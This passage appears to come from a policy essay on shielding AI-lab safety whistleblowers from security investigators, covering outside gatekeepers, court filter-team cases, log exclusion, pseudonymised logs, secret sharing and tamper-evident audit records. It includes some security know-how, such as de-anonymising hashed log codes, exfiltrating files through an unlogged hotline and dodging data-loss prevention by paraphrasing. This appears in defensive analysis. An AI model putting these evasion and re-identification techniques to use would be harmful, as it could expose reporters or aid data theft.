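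The case is even harder if the critic is later accused of a leak, as Leopold Aschenbrenner was. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), OpenAI told the Times that it had dealt with the hack he complained about, and informed the board, before he joined. If the people he criticised had any part in the inquiry that preceded his dismissal, outsiders would struggle to tell a fair finding from revenge, so keeping those people out would have protected both him and OpenAI.

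### When the report needs the logs

Compliance may have to check whether the researcher's test ran for four days. If it asks security who opened the test spreadsheet, the answer will be a list of possible reporters. Compliance can instead get the start and finish times from the testing system's records without anybody being named. It should therefore check system records before asking what people did, and go to the engineers who run the testing system before going to security.

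Even a question about machines reveals which test the report concerns. Compliance could hide this by asking for the running times of all 12 tests from that quarter. If a separate team of eight ran each test, anyone who guesses that a report prompted the request has 96 possible authors to consider instead of eight. This fails if 11 of the tests ran for ten days and one ran for four, because the shorter test stands out.

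Investigating some allegations requires records about people. If the researcher writes that her manager used a colleague's password to stop the test, someone has to examine the manager's activity. They can limit the search to the manager's account and the hour in question, so that the analyst learns more about the manager than about the researcher. The second premise is therefore false as a general rule, but a careful compliance officer can make it true more often than it first appears.

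### When the general counsel oversees both units

The general counsel, a company's chief lawyer, often oversees compliance and may also direct sensitive security investigations. Suppose a lab's general counsel receives the researcher's report from Compliance and a list of hotline visitors from security, perhaps for an unrelated inquiry. He can then work out who she is, even though the two units have stayed apart as the rules require. OpenAI's policy doesn't show whom its Security Legal team answers to.

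The general counsel isn't a neutral judge of exceptions either, because his job is to protect the company and the reporter may be about to sue it. He is also the executive most likely to see the legal advantage of never learning her name, and a prudent general counsel might refuse a search that an angry chief executive wanted. But the reporter's safety would then depend on his judgement of the company's interests, which may change. The lab could avoid this by having Compliance report to a board committee on anything that involves a reporter's identity.

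The wording of the exceptions matters, as does who decides them. A threat of violence is a good reason to trace a message, and outsiders can recognise the threat by reading the message. An exception for malicious reports is much riskier because the accused will nearly always think the report is malicious, as Jes Staley did at Barclays.

### Who would notice a breach

The fourth premise is probably the weakest. An analyst can search for hotline visitors in a minute, and the reporter has no way of knowing. The lab may log its analysts' searches, but security staff usually maintain that log too.

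Suppose security analysts run 2,000 searches a month and an auditor reads 100 of them at random. Any one improper search then has a 5% chance of being read. The auditor would do better to read every search that includes the hotline's address, since there should be very few. An analyst could get around this by listing all the websites one team had visited and picking out the hotline by eye. An audit of searches also wouldn't catch a manager who asks around the office to find out who made a report.

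Audits are still useful because analysts who know they may be asked about a search have a good reason to refuse improper requests.

### Barriers in banks and screens in law firms

Banks have had a similar problem for decades. Bankers advising on a takeover know secrets that the bank's own traders could profit from. An information barrier keeps the two groups apart with separate offices, computer permissions and managers. A compliance unit, often called the control room, knows which companies the bank holds secrets about and watches trading in their shares. If the bankers need help from someone on the other side of the barrier, the control room approves and records the contact, and that person then faces the same trading restrictions as the bankers.

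US law has required securities firms since 1988 to maintain and enforce written procedures against misuse of material nonpublic information. Barriers between departments have still failed. In 2003 ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle allegations that their investment bankers had improperly influenced research analysts who were supposed to be independent. The settlement required legal or compliance staff to chaperone some conversations between bankers and analysts. In 2012 Goldman Sachs paid $22 million over weekly "huddles" at which its analysts shared trading ideas with its traders. The SEC found that the firm's procedures didn't adequately guard against the risk that analysts would reveal unpublished changes to their research.

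In both cases people had a business reason to talk across the barrier. An executive who wants to know who complained about him has a more personal one. Banking regulators can also use suspicious trades to detect that information has crossed the barrier. An AI lab's auditor has no similar trading data to show that a manager has learned the researcher's name and quietly stopped giving her good projects.

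Law firms use ethical screens when they hire a lawyer who used to work for the other side in a case. The firm bars her from the files, forbids colleagues to discuss the case with her and gives her no share of the fee. The American Bar Association's model rules also require written notice to the former client, who can then ask questions or object. In *Kirk v. First American Title* (2010), a California appeals court held that a screen can sometimes prevent a firm's disqualification, but the firm has to prove the screen was timely and effective.

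British judges were stricter in 1998, when the House of Lords stopped the accounting firm KPMG from working on an investigation into the affairs of a former client, Prince Jefri Bolkiah of Brunei. KPMG had set up a barrier to keep his confidential information from the staff on the investigation, but the judges doubted that a barrier improvised inside one department, among people used to working together, would work. A lab that starts separating its staff after a damaging leak would be in much the same position.

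These examples suggest that a lab should separate security staff from reports before the separation is needed, and should have to prove that it works. But a bank or law firm can usually keep a person away from a secret entirely, whereas the logs a security analyst has to search every day contain traces of the reporter's activity.

### Prosecutors' filter teams

Prosecutors face a problem closer to the analyst's when they lawfully seize a mass of records but may read only some of them. The rest may be privileged, meaning the law protects them from disclosure, as it does most confidential messages between lawyers and clients. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the US Justice Department typically gives the sorting to a filter team of prosecutors and agents who aren't working on the case and who pass on only the records that aren't privileged. Another firm, Ballard Spahr (2022), says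 judges mostly left these teams alone for a long time.

That changed when federal agents searched a Baltimore law firm in June 2019. They suspected one of its partners of obstructing an investigation into his client, and they copied his whole mailbox of about 52,000 emails. Only 116 of those were to or from that client or mentioned the client's surname. The filter team worked in the US Attorney's Greenbelt office, and the investigating prosecutors worked in the Baltimore one. But the same US Attorney's Office was also investigating or prosecuting some of the firm's other clients, whose messages were in the mailbox.

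The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the arrangement in *In re: Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* (King, 2019). It held that judges must decide disputes about privilege and can't delegate them to the government, especially when the government has an interest in the result. A magistrate judge had also approved the team before the search, after hearing only from prosecutors, so she couldn't have known how little of the material would be relevant. The court pointed to an earlier Maryland case in which a filter team had improperly given prosecutors thousands of potentially privileged documents. It ordered a magistrate judge to sort the files instead, but the team had already gone through most of them.

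A leak investigation in 2026 had a similar result. FBI agents investigating a government contractor searched the home of Washington Post journalist Hannah Natanson and took six devices. It was the Justice Department's first raid on a journalist's home in a national-security leak inquiry, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (2026). The warrant covered only records connected with the contractor, but Natanson had almost 1,200 confidential sources.

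The government proposed having its own filter team sort the data. Magistrate Judge William Porter of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected the plan in a February *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), comparing it to leaving "the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse". He withdrew the government's permission to open the data, ordered the return of everything outside the warrant and said the court would do the review. The government had earlier told him it would not give up the plain-view doctrine, which lets investigators use evidence of other crimes found during a lawful search. Judge Anthony Trenga of the same court upheld Porter's decision in May in a second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026).

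Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, did not go this far in 2021. It allowed a filter team whose rules let the people claiming privilege see the documents first. These rulings also depend on legal privileges and constitutional limits that don't restrict a private company searching its own logs, so no court would order a lab to hire a gatekeeper because of them.

The judges' practical reasoning still applies well to AI labs. Both Virginia judges accepted that the government had a real crime to investigate and was entitled to some of the records, but they objected to letting an interested party look through everything else to find them. Assigning the search to colleagues in another office didn't solve this problem in Baltimore, and a lab is unlikely to solve it by assigning the search to other staff in its security department.

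### A leak inquiry with a gatekeeper

A lab could use the courts' approach for leak inquiries that may reveal who made a report. In the earlier example, a newspaper prints three sentences from the researcher's anonymous report. Fifteen other people had the text, and investigators think the author is three times as likely to have leaked it as any one of them.

Before anyone searches, the head of security writes down the purpose, which is to find out who gave the newspaper the text. He also records the facts that justify an inquiry and the harm the leak has done. Finding the author or finding out who is unhappy about testing would not be an acceptable purpose.

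The request then goes to a gatekeeper outside the company, perhaps a retired judge or a lawyer from a firm that does no other work for the lab. A board committee appoints the gatekeeper for a fixed term, so executives can't dismiss one who refuses a request. The Fourth Circuit has objected to approval granted after hearing from only one side, a problem here because the researcher can't argue her case without revealing her identity. The lab could pay a second lawyer to argue for the unidentified author. The gatekeeper could also put questions to her through the hotline, if it allows anonymous replies.

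The gatekeeper approves a narrow query. Analysts may check whether any of the 15 known readers copied the report, printed it or sent it outside the company between the day they received it and the day the newspaper published. They may not search for hotline visitors or for people who opened the test spreadsheet. The results go first to the gatekeeper, who passes on only what is relevant to the leak.

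This restraint costs something, but on these numbers not a great deal. If the logs reveal the leaker half the time, a search limited to the 15 readers succeeds with probability

0.5 × 15 / 18 ≈ 42%.

A search that also covered the author would succeed 50% of the time at best, and the company would first have to identify her.

The approval also includes a stop rule. If an analyst finds a message showing that the researcher sent one of the 15 a draft of the report before she filed it, he stops reading, seals the message and tells only the gatekeeper. He may not use what he has seen or take any further part in an inquiry about her. In effect, the security team agrees in advance to what the government refused in the Natanson case. If the inquiry finds nothing on the 15 readers, it ends unless the gatekeeper accepts a new request with stronger reasons, such as evidence that the leaker has also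 taken model weights.

Finally, the gatekeeper sends the board committee a record of who asked for the search and why, which queries analysts ran, how many people's data they saw and whether the stop rule was triggered. The record omits the researcher's name. SB 53 already requires large labs to share anonymous disclosures with directors every quarter, so the committee could consider both at the same meeting.

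An analyst with full access to the logs can break these rules and search without the gatekeeper, unless the lab also makes that technically impossible, for example by splitting a decryption key between the two.

### What a security chief would say

A security chief would probably object first to the delay, since a thief can copy files in minutes and courts can take months. The Washington Post asked for its journalist's devices back on 21 January. Judge Trenga ruled on who should search them 103 days later, and the review had still not begun by then.

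But on the first day, the court ordered the government to preserve the data without reading it. A lab's analysts could likewise block a transfer, suspend an account and preserve the logs immediately, and ask the gatekeeper only before looking for something that might identify a reporter. Most security alerts have nothing to do with reporters and would never reach the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper on call could reasonably answer within a day, and in the newspaper case that delay does little harm because the text is already public.

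Tip-offs are a more serious worry, since a leaker who hears about an inquiry can delete messages. Prosecutors in Baltimore argued that sharing their search terms would reveal to the suspected partner what they were looking for. In the Natanson case, the court told the government to propose two lists of search terms and allowed it to show the confidential one to the court alone. A lab could guard against tip-offs in the same way, by having its gatekeeper review a query in secret. The second lawyer would also know about the query, so some risk remains, but neither lawyer works at the company or is likely to be friends with the suspect.

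The government also argued that a judge wouldn't recognise classified material. Judge Trenga replied that the relevant documents concerned a specific subject and that both sides could help identify them. A gatekeeper at an AI lab would need similar help, because an outside lawyer may not know which details of a training method are worth millions. Using a gatekeeper also means showing secrets to one more person, who might be an attractive target for a spy.

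One objection is that a spy could file a safety report as cover and, if the rule is badly written, claim protection when an analyst notices him copying sensitive documents. The rule should therefore protect only the fact that somebody made a report. If an alert shows that an employee has copied model weights, analysts can investigate the copying as usual and ignore his hotline visits. A stop rule that ended the whole investigation whenever a hotline visit appeared would let spies escape investigation by visiting the hotline.

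He might still say that he was collecting evidence. The gatekeeper can compare what he took with what his report needed, which is easy if he reported a shortened test and copied the weights. It's much harder if he took two confidential memos that concern the test but also describe a valuable design, and the procedure might then delay his exposure or let him escape. A lab that adopts the procedure accepts this risk to get reports it wouldn't otherwise receive. Nobody has good figures for the size of the risk or the number of extra reports.

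### What labs have adopted

The published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic contain only the easier parts of this.

| Element | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports go to another unit | Yes, to Compliance, though Security may lead misconduct inquiries | Yes, to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Ban on seeking a reporter's identity | In the 2024 policy but not the 2026 one | None published |
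| Ban on using accidental knowledge | None published; in the EU, limits on passing on a reporter's identity | None published |
| Outside gatekeeper for searches | None published | None published |
| Record of such searches for the board | None published, though a board committee may see the concerns themselves | None published, though it promises internal and external reviews of compliance |

Either company may have internal rules that go further, and so may labs that publish less. Labs have good reason to keep the details of a leak inquiry private, since a leaker could study them, but that reason doesn't apply to most of the elements in the table. For example, publishing a rule that executives may not ask who used the hotline wouldn't help a spy, and it might be very useful to an employee deciding whether to call.

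## Limiting by technical means what security staff can look up

A rule against searching for hotline callers may persuade an employee to call, but an analyst can still break it. A lab can prevent some searches by not storing certain records. It can also hide the names in its logs so that an analyst needs other people's cooperation to see one. Companies can already buy some of these protections, while others exist only as proposals or research prototypes.

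### Leaving hotline visits out of the logs

The simplest measure is never to record visits to the hotline's website. Nobody at the company, including administrators and executives, can then look up who visited it.

An Italian case suggests that European law may sometimes require such limits. In April 2022 Italy's data protection authority fined a public hospital in Perugia €40,000, according to a summary published by the European Data Protection Board. The hospital's firewall logged connections to its whistleblowing app, and somebody could have used those logs to track potential whistleblowers, though the summary doesn't describe anyone doing so. The logs alone might not have led to a fine, because the hospital had other failings, such as not telling staff how it handled their data.

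A lab would have to exclude the hotline's address from every system that records web traffic, including the DNS server, the firewall, data-loss prevention, endpoint telemetry and the central log store. If even one of them recorded a visit, security staff could still look it up. Each system should drop the entry before storing it, since an entry deleted later may survive in a backup. An auditor could check this by opening the hotline from a test laptop at a known time and then searching every system for the visit.

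If the hotline is the only site the lab excludes from telemetry, an analyst who sees that the researcher's browser was open for 12 minutes with no site listed can guess that she visited the hotline. The lab could also exclude other sensitive sites, such as the one staff use for health benefits. If 25 people visit the hotline in a month and 1,000 visit the benefits site, only about 2% of the gaps in the record come from the hotline.

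The hotline vendor must also avoid keeping records. WhistleblowingIT, an Italian project that provides reporting channels, configures its software, system logs and firewalls not to record IP addresses or browser details. It also supports Tor, a network that hides where a visitor is connecting from. But few people use Tor on a work laptop, so a connection to it may attract more attention than an ordinary visit to the hotline.

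Excluding one or two addresses does little to weaken ordinary detection, apart from the risk that a thief will use them. Investigators also keep their other evidence. In the earlier overlap calculation, the investigator would lose the list of 25 hotline visitors but still have the list of 120 people who opened the document.

### Deleting records sooner

A lab can delete web records after a short time, so that anyone who starts looking later can't see old visits. Garante Privacy (2025), the Italian data protection authority, described a region whose contractor kept browsing logs for 12 months and email metadata for 90 days. In another case, according to AteneoWeb, the authority ordered a municipality to delete personal data from its browsing logs and fined it €84,000 for unlawfully processing staff data. That case also involved health information.

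Suppose the researcher's lab deletes browsing records after 30 days. She reports the shortened test in April, and by the time a newspaper prints part of her report in June, the record of her visit is gone. But if her manager starts looking on the day the report arrives, the record will still exist. Short retention therefore protects her better from a later leak inquiry than from an angry recipient who investigates immediately. A lawsuit can also force a company to stop deleting relevant records, possibly when she most needs them deleted.

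Deleting records early can destroy evidence of thefts that are discovered late. If nobody notices an intruder for six months, the only evidence of how he got in may have been in records from the first week. A lab could reduce this risk by keeping access logs for model weights for years and browsing records for a month, because the access logs contain little information about who visited a whistleblower hotline.

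### Running alarms on codes instead of names

Researchers have worked since at least 2000 on logs that replace each name with a pseudonym. Security software can still detect that the same account opened 900 files and then connected to an unfamiliar server. It flags the pseudonym, and an analyst learns the name only if some condition is met. This hides routine activity from analysts without discarding the records.

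An analyst can identify the person behind a code if it was made in the obvious way, by putting an email address through a hash function. This calculation turns any text into a fixed-length string and is very hard to reverse, but the analyst doesn't need to reverse it. At a lab with 4,000 staff, he can hash every address on his own computer, probably in well under a second, and look for the matching code.

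Zimmer, Petersen and colleagues (2019), in *PEEPLL*, describe a framework that makes this much harder. It works roughly as follows:

1. A program beside each source of log data removes the name and converts it into a token, using a secret key.
2. The program sends the token to a separate "vault", which doesn't have the key and so can't easily work out the name.
3. The vault looks up the token in a table. If it finds one, it returns the random code already assigned to that person, and otherwise it creates a new one.
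4. The program puts the code in the log entry and sends the entry to the security team.

If badge readers, laptops and email servers all use this process, each person has the same code in every system. The security team can then connect a person's actions without seeing her name, and the vault stores neither her name nor her log entries.

At the start of each new period, the vault deletes its table and everybody gets a new code. This keeps analysts from building a profile of someone over several years, but it makes slow theft harder to detect. If an alarm goes off at 100 sensitive files per code and a thief copies 30 a month, a permanent code would set it off in the fourth month, when his total reaches 120. With monthly codes, the software counts him as four people who copied 30 files each. Behaviour analytics would also have to relearn what is normal for each person every month. Once the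 vault has deleted the table, the lab can't use it to put names to old entries.

Other details in the log can help detection but make it easier to work out whom a code refers to. An alarm for people who read another team's files requires a record of which team each code belongs to, and the team may have only eight members. *Trust and Risk-Based Access Control for Privacy Preserving Threat Detection Systems* (Metoui, Bezzi and Armando, 2016) argues for balancing anonymisation against what each phase of an investigation requires. For instance, an analyst might see only codes while looking for unusual patterns and get team names after an alarm.

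### When to recover a name

Zimmer and colleagues leave the process for recovering a name to future work. An older paper by Biskup and Flegel, *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection*, proposes tying recovery to a threshold built into the system, so that recovery doesn't depend on a mechanism that a potential adversary might control.

In this kind of design, each suspicious event supplies one piece of the information needed to recover a name. If the threshold is five, the first four events reveal nothing about the name, and the fifth reveals it. Flegel, in *Evaluating a Pseudonymizer Using APES Basic Building Blocks*, stresses that investigators can then match names only to the codes involved in that suspicion. Everyone else's name stays hidden, even if an executive demands it.

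A technical limit on lookups protects an employee only if the list of suspicious events is sensible. If the list uses the same signs as behaviour analytics, a conscientious reporter might reach the threshold too. Whoever edits the list can add "visited the hotline" to it, so a lab would need somebody outside security to approve changes to the list.

The alternative is to let people decide, and to make it mathematically impossible for one of them to recover a name alone.

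### Hiding staff number 42

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this, called secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose the researcher's staff number is 42 and the lab wants any two of three people to be able to recover it. A computer picks a random number from 0 to 96, in this case 17, and calculates

42 + 17x (mod 97),

where "mod 97" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97. It then gives one result, called a share, to each person:

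| Holder | x | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 | 59 |
| Compliance | 2 | 76 |
| Outside lawyer | 3 | 93 |

The computer then deletes the 42 and the 17. The three shares lie on a straight line, and the staff number is the line's value at x = 0. If Security and Compliance combine their shares, they can calculate that the line rises by 76 − 59 = 17 at each step, so the staff number is 59 − 17 = 42. Security and the lawyer have shares two steps apart, so they divide 93 − 59 = 34 by 2 and also get 17. Compliance and the lawyer get 93 − 76 = 17 and go back two steps from 76, which again gives 42.

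Security's share alone reveals nothing about the staff number. A share of 59 could come from staff number 10 and random number 49, since 10 + 49 = 59, or from staff number 80 and random number 76, since 80 + 76 = 156, which leaves a remainder of 59 when divided by 97. For each staff number from 0 to 96, exactly one random number would produce this share, and all the random numbers were equally likely. Without the remainder step, security could tell from a share of 59 that the staff number was no higher than 59.

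A lab with 4,000 staff would need a prime number larger than 97, such as 4,001. To require three people instead of two, the computer would use a curve with an x² term, because two points don't determine such a curve. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) explains that, in general, any group smaller than the threshold learns nothing about the secret, even if its members collude.

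Splitting every log entry this way would waste storage. *A Secure and Privacy-Friendly Logging Scheme* (2024) points out that with Shamir's method each share is at least as large as the secret, so a terabyte of logs split three ways would need at least 3 terabytes. A lab could instead encrypt the table of names and split only the key. But once two people have rebuilt the key to find one name, they can read the whole table.

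Petersen (2018) presented a prototype that avoids this. Each holder uses their own piece of the key to partly decrypt a single code, and the combined results reveal that one name without anybody rebuilding the key. This is much better for a leak inquiry, because approving one search doesn't expose the other 3,999 employees. No AI lab is publicly known to use anything like it.

### Who should hold the shares

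If Security, Compliance and an outside lawyer each hold a share, and any two shares are enough to recover a name, Security and Compliance can recover it without the lawyer. Requiring two shares may be enough to stop a curious analyst, but both units may answer to the same general counsel, and either the general counsel or the chief executive could tell them to combine their shares.

The lab can change this by giving the lawyer two shares out of four and setting the threshold at three. The lawyer can then recover a name with either Security or Compliance, but Security and Compliance can't do it without the lawyer. If the lawyer is also the outside gatekeeper for leak inquiries, an analyst can no longer get a name from the coded logs without the gatekeeper.

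This makes recovery slower. If each holder has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others, at least two of the three will answer in that time about 97% of the time. If the lawyer has to be one of them, that falls to about 89%. The lab could appoint a second lawyer as a substitute, but this gives a spy or an impatient executive another person to pressure.

As with the gatekeeper, security staff could still block a transfer or suspend an account while they wait. They would need only the employee's code, provided the access-control system can match it to an account without showing them the name. A suspended employee will probably call the help desk within minutes, and then somebody will know who it is. That hardly matters if the alarm is about stolen weights, but it means the lab shouldn't suspend accounts over weak alarms.

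### Recognising the person behind a code

An analyst may be able to identify a colleague without anybody's share. Suppose he knows that she works late on Tuesdays, was away in the second week of March and uses a particular building. If each of these facts is true of one in ten of the other staff and the facts are unrelated, about four other people at a lab of 4,000 will match all three. A fourth such fact reduces the expected number to 0.4. Once he has found her code, he can read everything else recorded under it until the code changes.

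On a small project, one fact may be enough to identify the person behind a pseudonym. If eight people worked on the shortened test and one of them ran it on a Sunday, everybody on the team probably knows who it was. Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that full privacy through pseudonyms seems inherently impossible. They present their framework as a way to reduce exposure, which fairly describes its value to a reporter.

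Copies of the original records are a bigger practical problem. The program that replaces names with codes has to read the names first, and Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious version could keep its own list. Administrators may have backups, or raw copies made to fix a fault. Outside vendors also keep logs. If a lab buys its endpoint software from a security company, that company's cloud service may hold the same records under real names, and the lab's administrators can usually log in to it. Unless the lab restricts those accounts too, an analyst who knows where else to look could still identify the researcher.

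### What companies can already buy

Companies can already use a simpler form of coded monitoring. Microsoft sells Purview Insider Risk Management, which combines signals from across a company to find possible theft and leaks. Microsoft says the product hides user names by default, so that "Grace Taylor" might appear as "AnonIS8-988", and that this helps keep investigations objective. This benefits safety critics, because an analyst who doesn't know that an alert concerns a critic can't treat her more harshly for her criticism.

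Microsoft lists several gaps in the masking. Names still appear in activity metadata, in files, in alerts that a company exports through certain tools, and on the dashboard of an AI agent that sorts alerts. An administrator can also turn the masking off for everyone with one setting. Microsoft recommends keeping the number of people with the most powerful administrator role small, which is good advice, but some people will still have that role.

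In May 2026 Microsoft planned to start showing analysts the prompts staff had sent to AI tools, where these were linked to signs of risk. Names would be masked, but authorised analysts could unmask them, according to heise online's *Microsoft Purview*. The text of a prompt may also reveal who wrote it. If the researcher asks an assistant to help her describe "the test I stopped on Thursday", her code name is unlikely to protect her from anyone who knows the project.

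Purview also has a form of two-person approval. Microsoft says that its feature for capturing visual evidence of what someone does on a computer is off by default, and that creating a policy for it needs dual authorisation. According to eGroup's *Purview Insider Risk Management*, administrators submit capture requests, and people in a separate role can only review, approve or reject them. At the FDA, one approver's refusal would have stopped the screenshot software, though an approver who worked for the same managers might well have agreed.

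A lab could require the same two-person approval for revealing the name behind an account. This would hide the name from a single analyst, but it would be weaker than secret sharing because the server would still store the names in readable form, and an administrator could see them by changing the permissions. With secret sharing, the administrator could not read the names until enough holders of the shares cooperated.

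The documented drawbacks of masking are modest. For example, Purview's data risk graph doesn't work with masking turned on. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of how many insider thefts a team catches when it sees names and when it sees codes, which is what a security chief would most want to know.

### Recording every search

None of these measures stops analysts from misusing access they legitimately have, but a lab can at least keep a record of their lookups that they can't alter without being noticed. Maintaining the record takes work, but it doesn't weaken detection because analysts can still see everything they could before.

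*Strategies for Intrusion Monitoring in Cloud Services* (2024) proposes a suitable method, designed for logs in general. The system adds a short code to each entry, calculated from the entry, the previous code and a secret key. If somebody changes or removes entry 500, the code on entry 501 no longer matches. The system also splits the log among several machines using Shamir's secret-sharing method. With five machines, an investigator can rebuild the log from any three, so it survives if an intruder destroys two. The method is still a proposal, with no evidence from a company that uses it.

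Whoever has the secret key can alter an entry and recalculate all the later codes, so the security team shouldn't hold it. Someone could also delete the last few entries, since no later code would show that they were missing. The lab could detect both kinds of tampering by sending the newest code to an outside auditor every few minutes. The auditor wouldn't learn what anyone had searched for but could later prove that the record had changed.

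Searches through an AI assistant need a fuller record. Suppose an analyst pastes the researcher's report into an assistant and asks who on the testing team writes like this. The assistant might search Slack, read two hundred messages and suggest three names. If the log shows only that the assistant's account searched Slack, the auditor can't tell who asked or why. The record has to include the analyst's name, the question, each search the assistant ran, the documents it retrieved and its answer.

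An auditor who looks only for the hotline's address would miss this question, because it never mentions the hotline. The lab could catch it with data-loss prevention software. Compliance could make a digital fingerprint of each report, and the software could alert the auditor, not Security, when anyone outside the authorised group pastes a matching passage into an assistant. An analyst could get around this by paraphrasing the report, or by photographing it and using an assistant on his own phone, though that assistant wouldn't have the company's Slack archive.

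The search log also needs protection, because it shows the names analysts looked up in improper searches. The auditor should see codes instead of names there too.

### The hotline as a route for stealing data

A security chief has good reason to dislike an unlogged hotline, because a thief can use it to steal confidential files. The thief can attach a file to the hotline's form on his company laptop, and no system records the upload. Many hotlines give anonymous reporters a case number so that they can return to read replies. If the hotline also shows reporters what they sent, the thief can log in from home and download the file without an accomplice at the hotline.

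A lab could limit how much anyone can upload to its hotline, or accept only typed text. It could let people read replies but never retrieve what they submitted. It could also block the hotline on company devices and tell staff to use their own. How well these measures work depends on what is being stolen. A thief might want a model's weights (2 terabytes for a trillion weights at two bytes each), a 5-megabyte folder of training code, or a design secret that fits in 300 words. These sizes and limits are invented, but they aren't unusual.

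| Limit on the hotline | 2 TB of weights | 5 MB of code | 300-word secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads of up to 10 MB | 200,000 uploads | One upload | One upload |
| Text only, up to 20,000 characters | About 133 million forms | About 330 forms | One form |
| No retrieving what you sent | Only the hotline's recipients get it | Same | Same |
| Personal devices only | Thief must first get it onto his own device | Same | Thief can memorise it |

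The text figures assume that the thief converts the file into ordinary characters, which fits about 15,000 bytes into each form.

The objection is weak for model weights. Any reasonable cap on transfers would make the hotline far too slow for sending them, and the thief would still have to open them on systems that log everything, which would record who copied them even though the exclusion hides where they went.

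Neither a cap nor a text-only form stops somebody from sending a short design secret through the hotline. But he could also memorize it, write it on paper or photograph his screen, so the hotline adds little to the ways he could already leak it. The lab does lose one chance to catch a careless thief, because data-loss prevention software might have flagged him pasting the secret into another website.

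The code is the hardest case because it is too long to memorise and small enough to fit under the cap. A text-only form helps a lot, since sending the code would take 330 submissions, which would be conspicuous. The firewall could keep a daily total of the data sent to the hotline without recording which devices sent it. If the total rises from a few pages to several megabytes, the lab can close the form for an hour and investigate who copied large files that day, without asking who visited the hotline.

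Preventing people from retrieving what they sent helps against all three thefts, but only if the thief cannot get into the recipients' accounts. The exclusion must also be narrow, because companies that use the same hotline vendor may share one web address, and a thief could then send files to another company's form, where an accomplice collects them. The lab should therefore ask the vendor for its own address and exclude only that.

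These limits also affect honest reporters. With a text-only form, the researcher can't attach the spreadsheet that shows the test ended after four days. She can give its location and let Compliance fetch it, but she has to trust that nobody will change or delete it first. An outside recipient with permission to copy the file immediately would reduce that risk.

Sending everyone to personal devices closes the unlogged route from company laptops, and it may be the easiest option for a security chief to accept. It also deals with a danger that WhistleblowingIT considers particularly important, which is that staff may be able to reach the reporting system only from computers on the company's network. But the lab would have to tell people to use mobile data, because a phone on the office Wi-Fi still goes through the company's firewall. Some employees will forget and try the hotline from their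 work laptops. The lab could show them a page explaining what to do instead, and it shouldn't record who saw it.
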